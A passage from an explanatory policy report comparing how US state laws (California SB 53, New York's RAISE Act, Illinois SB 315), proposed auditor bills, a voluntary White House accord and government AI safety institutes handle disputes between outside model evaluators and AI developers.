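| Who decides? | The Commission, subject to court review | A court |
| What applies meanwhile? | The provider's duties, and interim measures in urgent cases | The developer's duties; the law has no procedure for holding back a model |

SB 53 provides no way to settle a dispute between an evaluator and a developer. Its closest provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to \$1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek those penalties, so an evaluator can't.

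The ban also doesn't apply to a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer reports that its model can't carry out a certain attack, and an outsider then succeeds by using five times the token budget. The developer's statement was wrong, but if its own test was sensible, it probably didn't break the law. The case against the developer would be stronger if it had already seen the outsider's result and left it out of its report.

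SB 53 is more helpful on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its public documents, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles the Californian law. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Penalties can reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. The Act doesn't require an outside audit either, and it gives evaluators no way to appeal when a developer rejects their findings.

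Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, but only from 2028. A developer may replace the audited model before the report is finished, so annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures than to finding a particular model's capability ceiling.

Two California bills deal with auditors. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. If developers can choose among several bodies, a developer rejected by a strict one may apply to another. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A misconduct report could expose a biased auditor, but it wouldn't resolve a developer's disagreement with an honest auditor about a model.

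### Promises and tests without legal force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so if a company rejects its auditor's finding, the auditor can't ask a court to enforce the Accord. A company that publicly lied about keeping its promises might face a consumer-protection case, but as in California, the case would concern the company's statement rather than its model.

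In the US, CAISI (now CAISSI) works through voluntary agreements with developers, which give it no power to demand a model or delay a release. The UK's AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests models by agreement and has no statutory powers over developers.

Because their findings impose no legal duties, a developer has no formal appeal against them.
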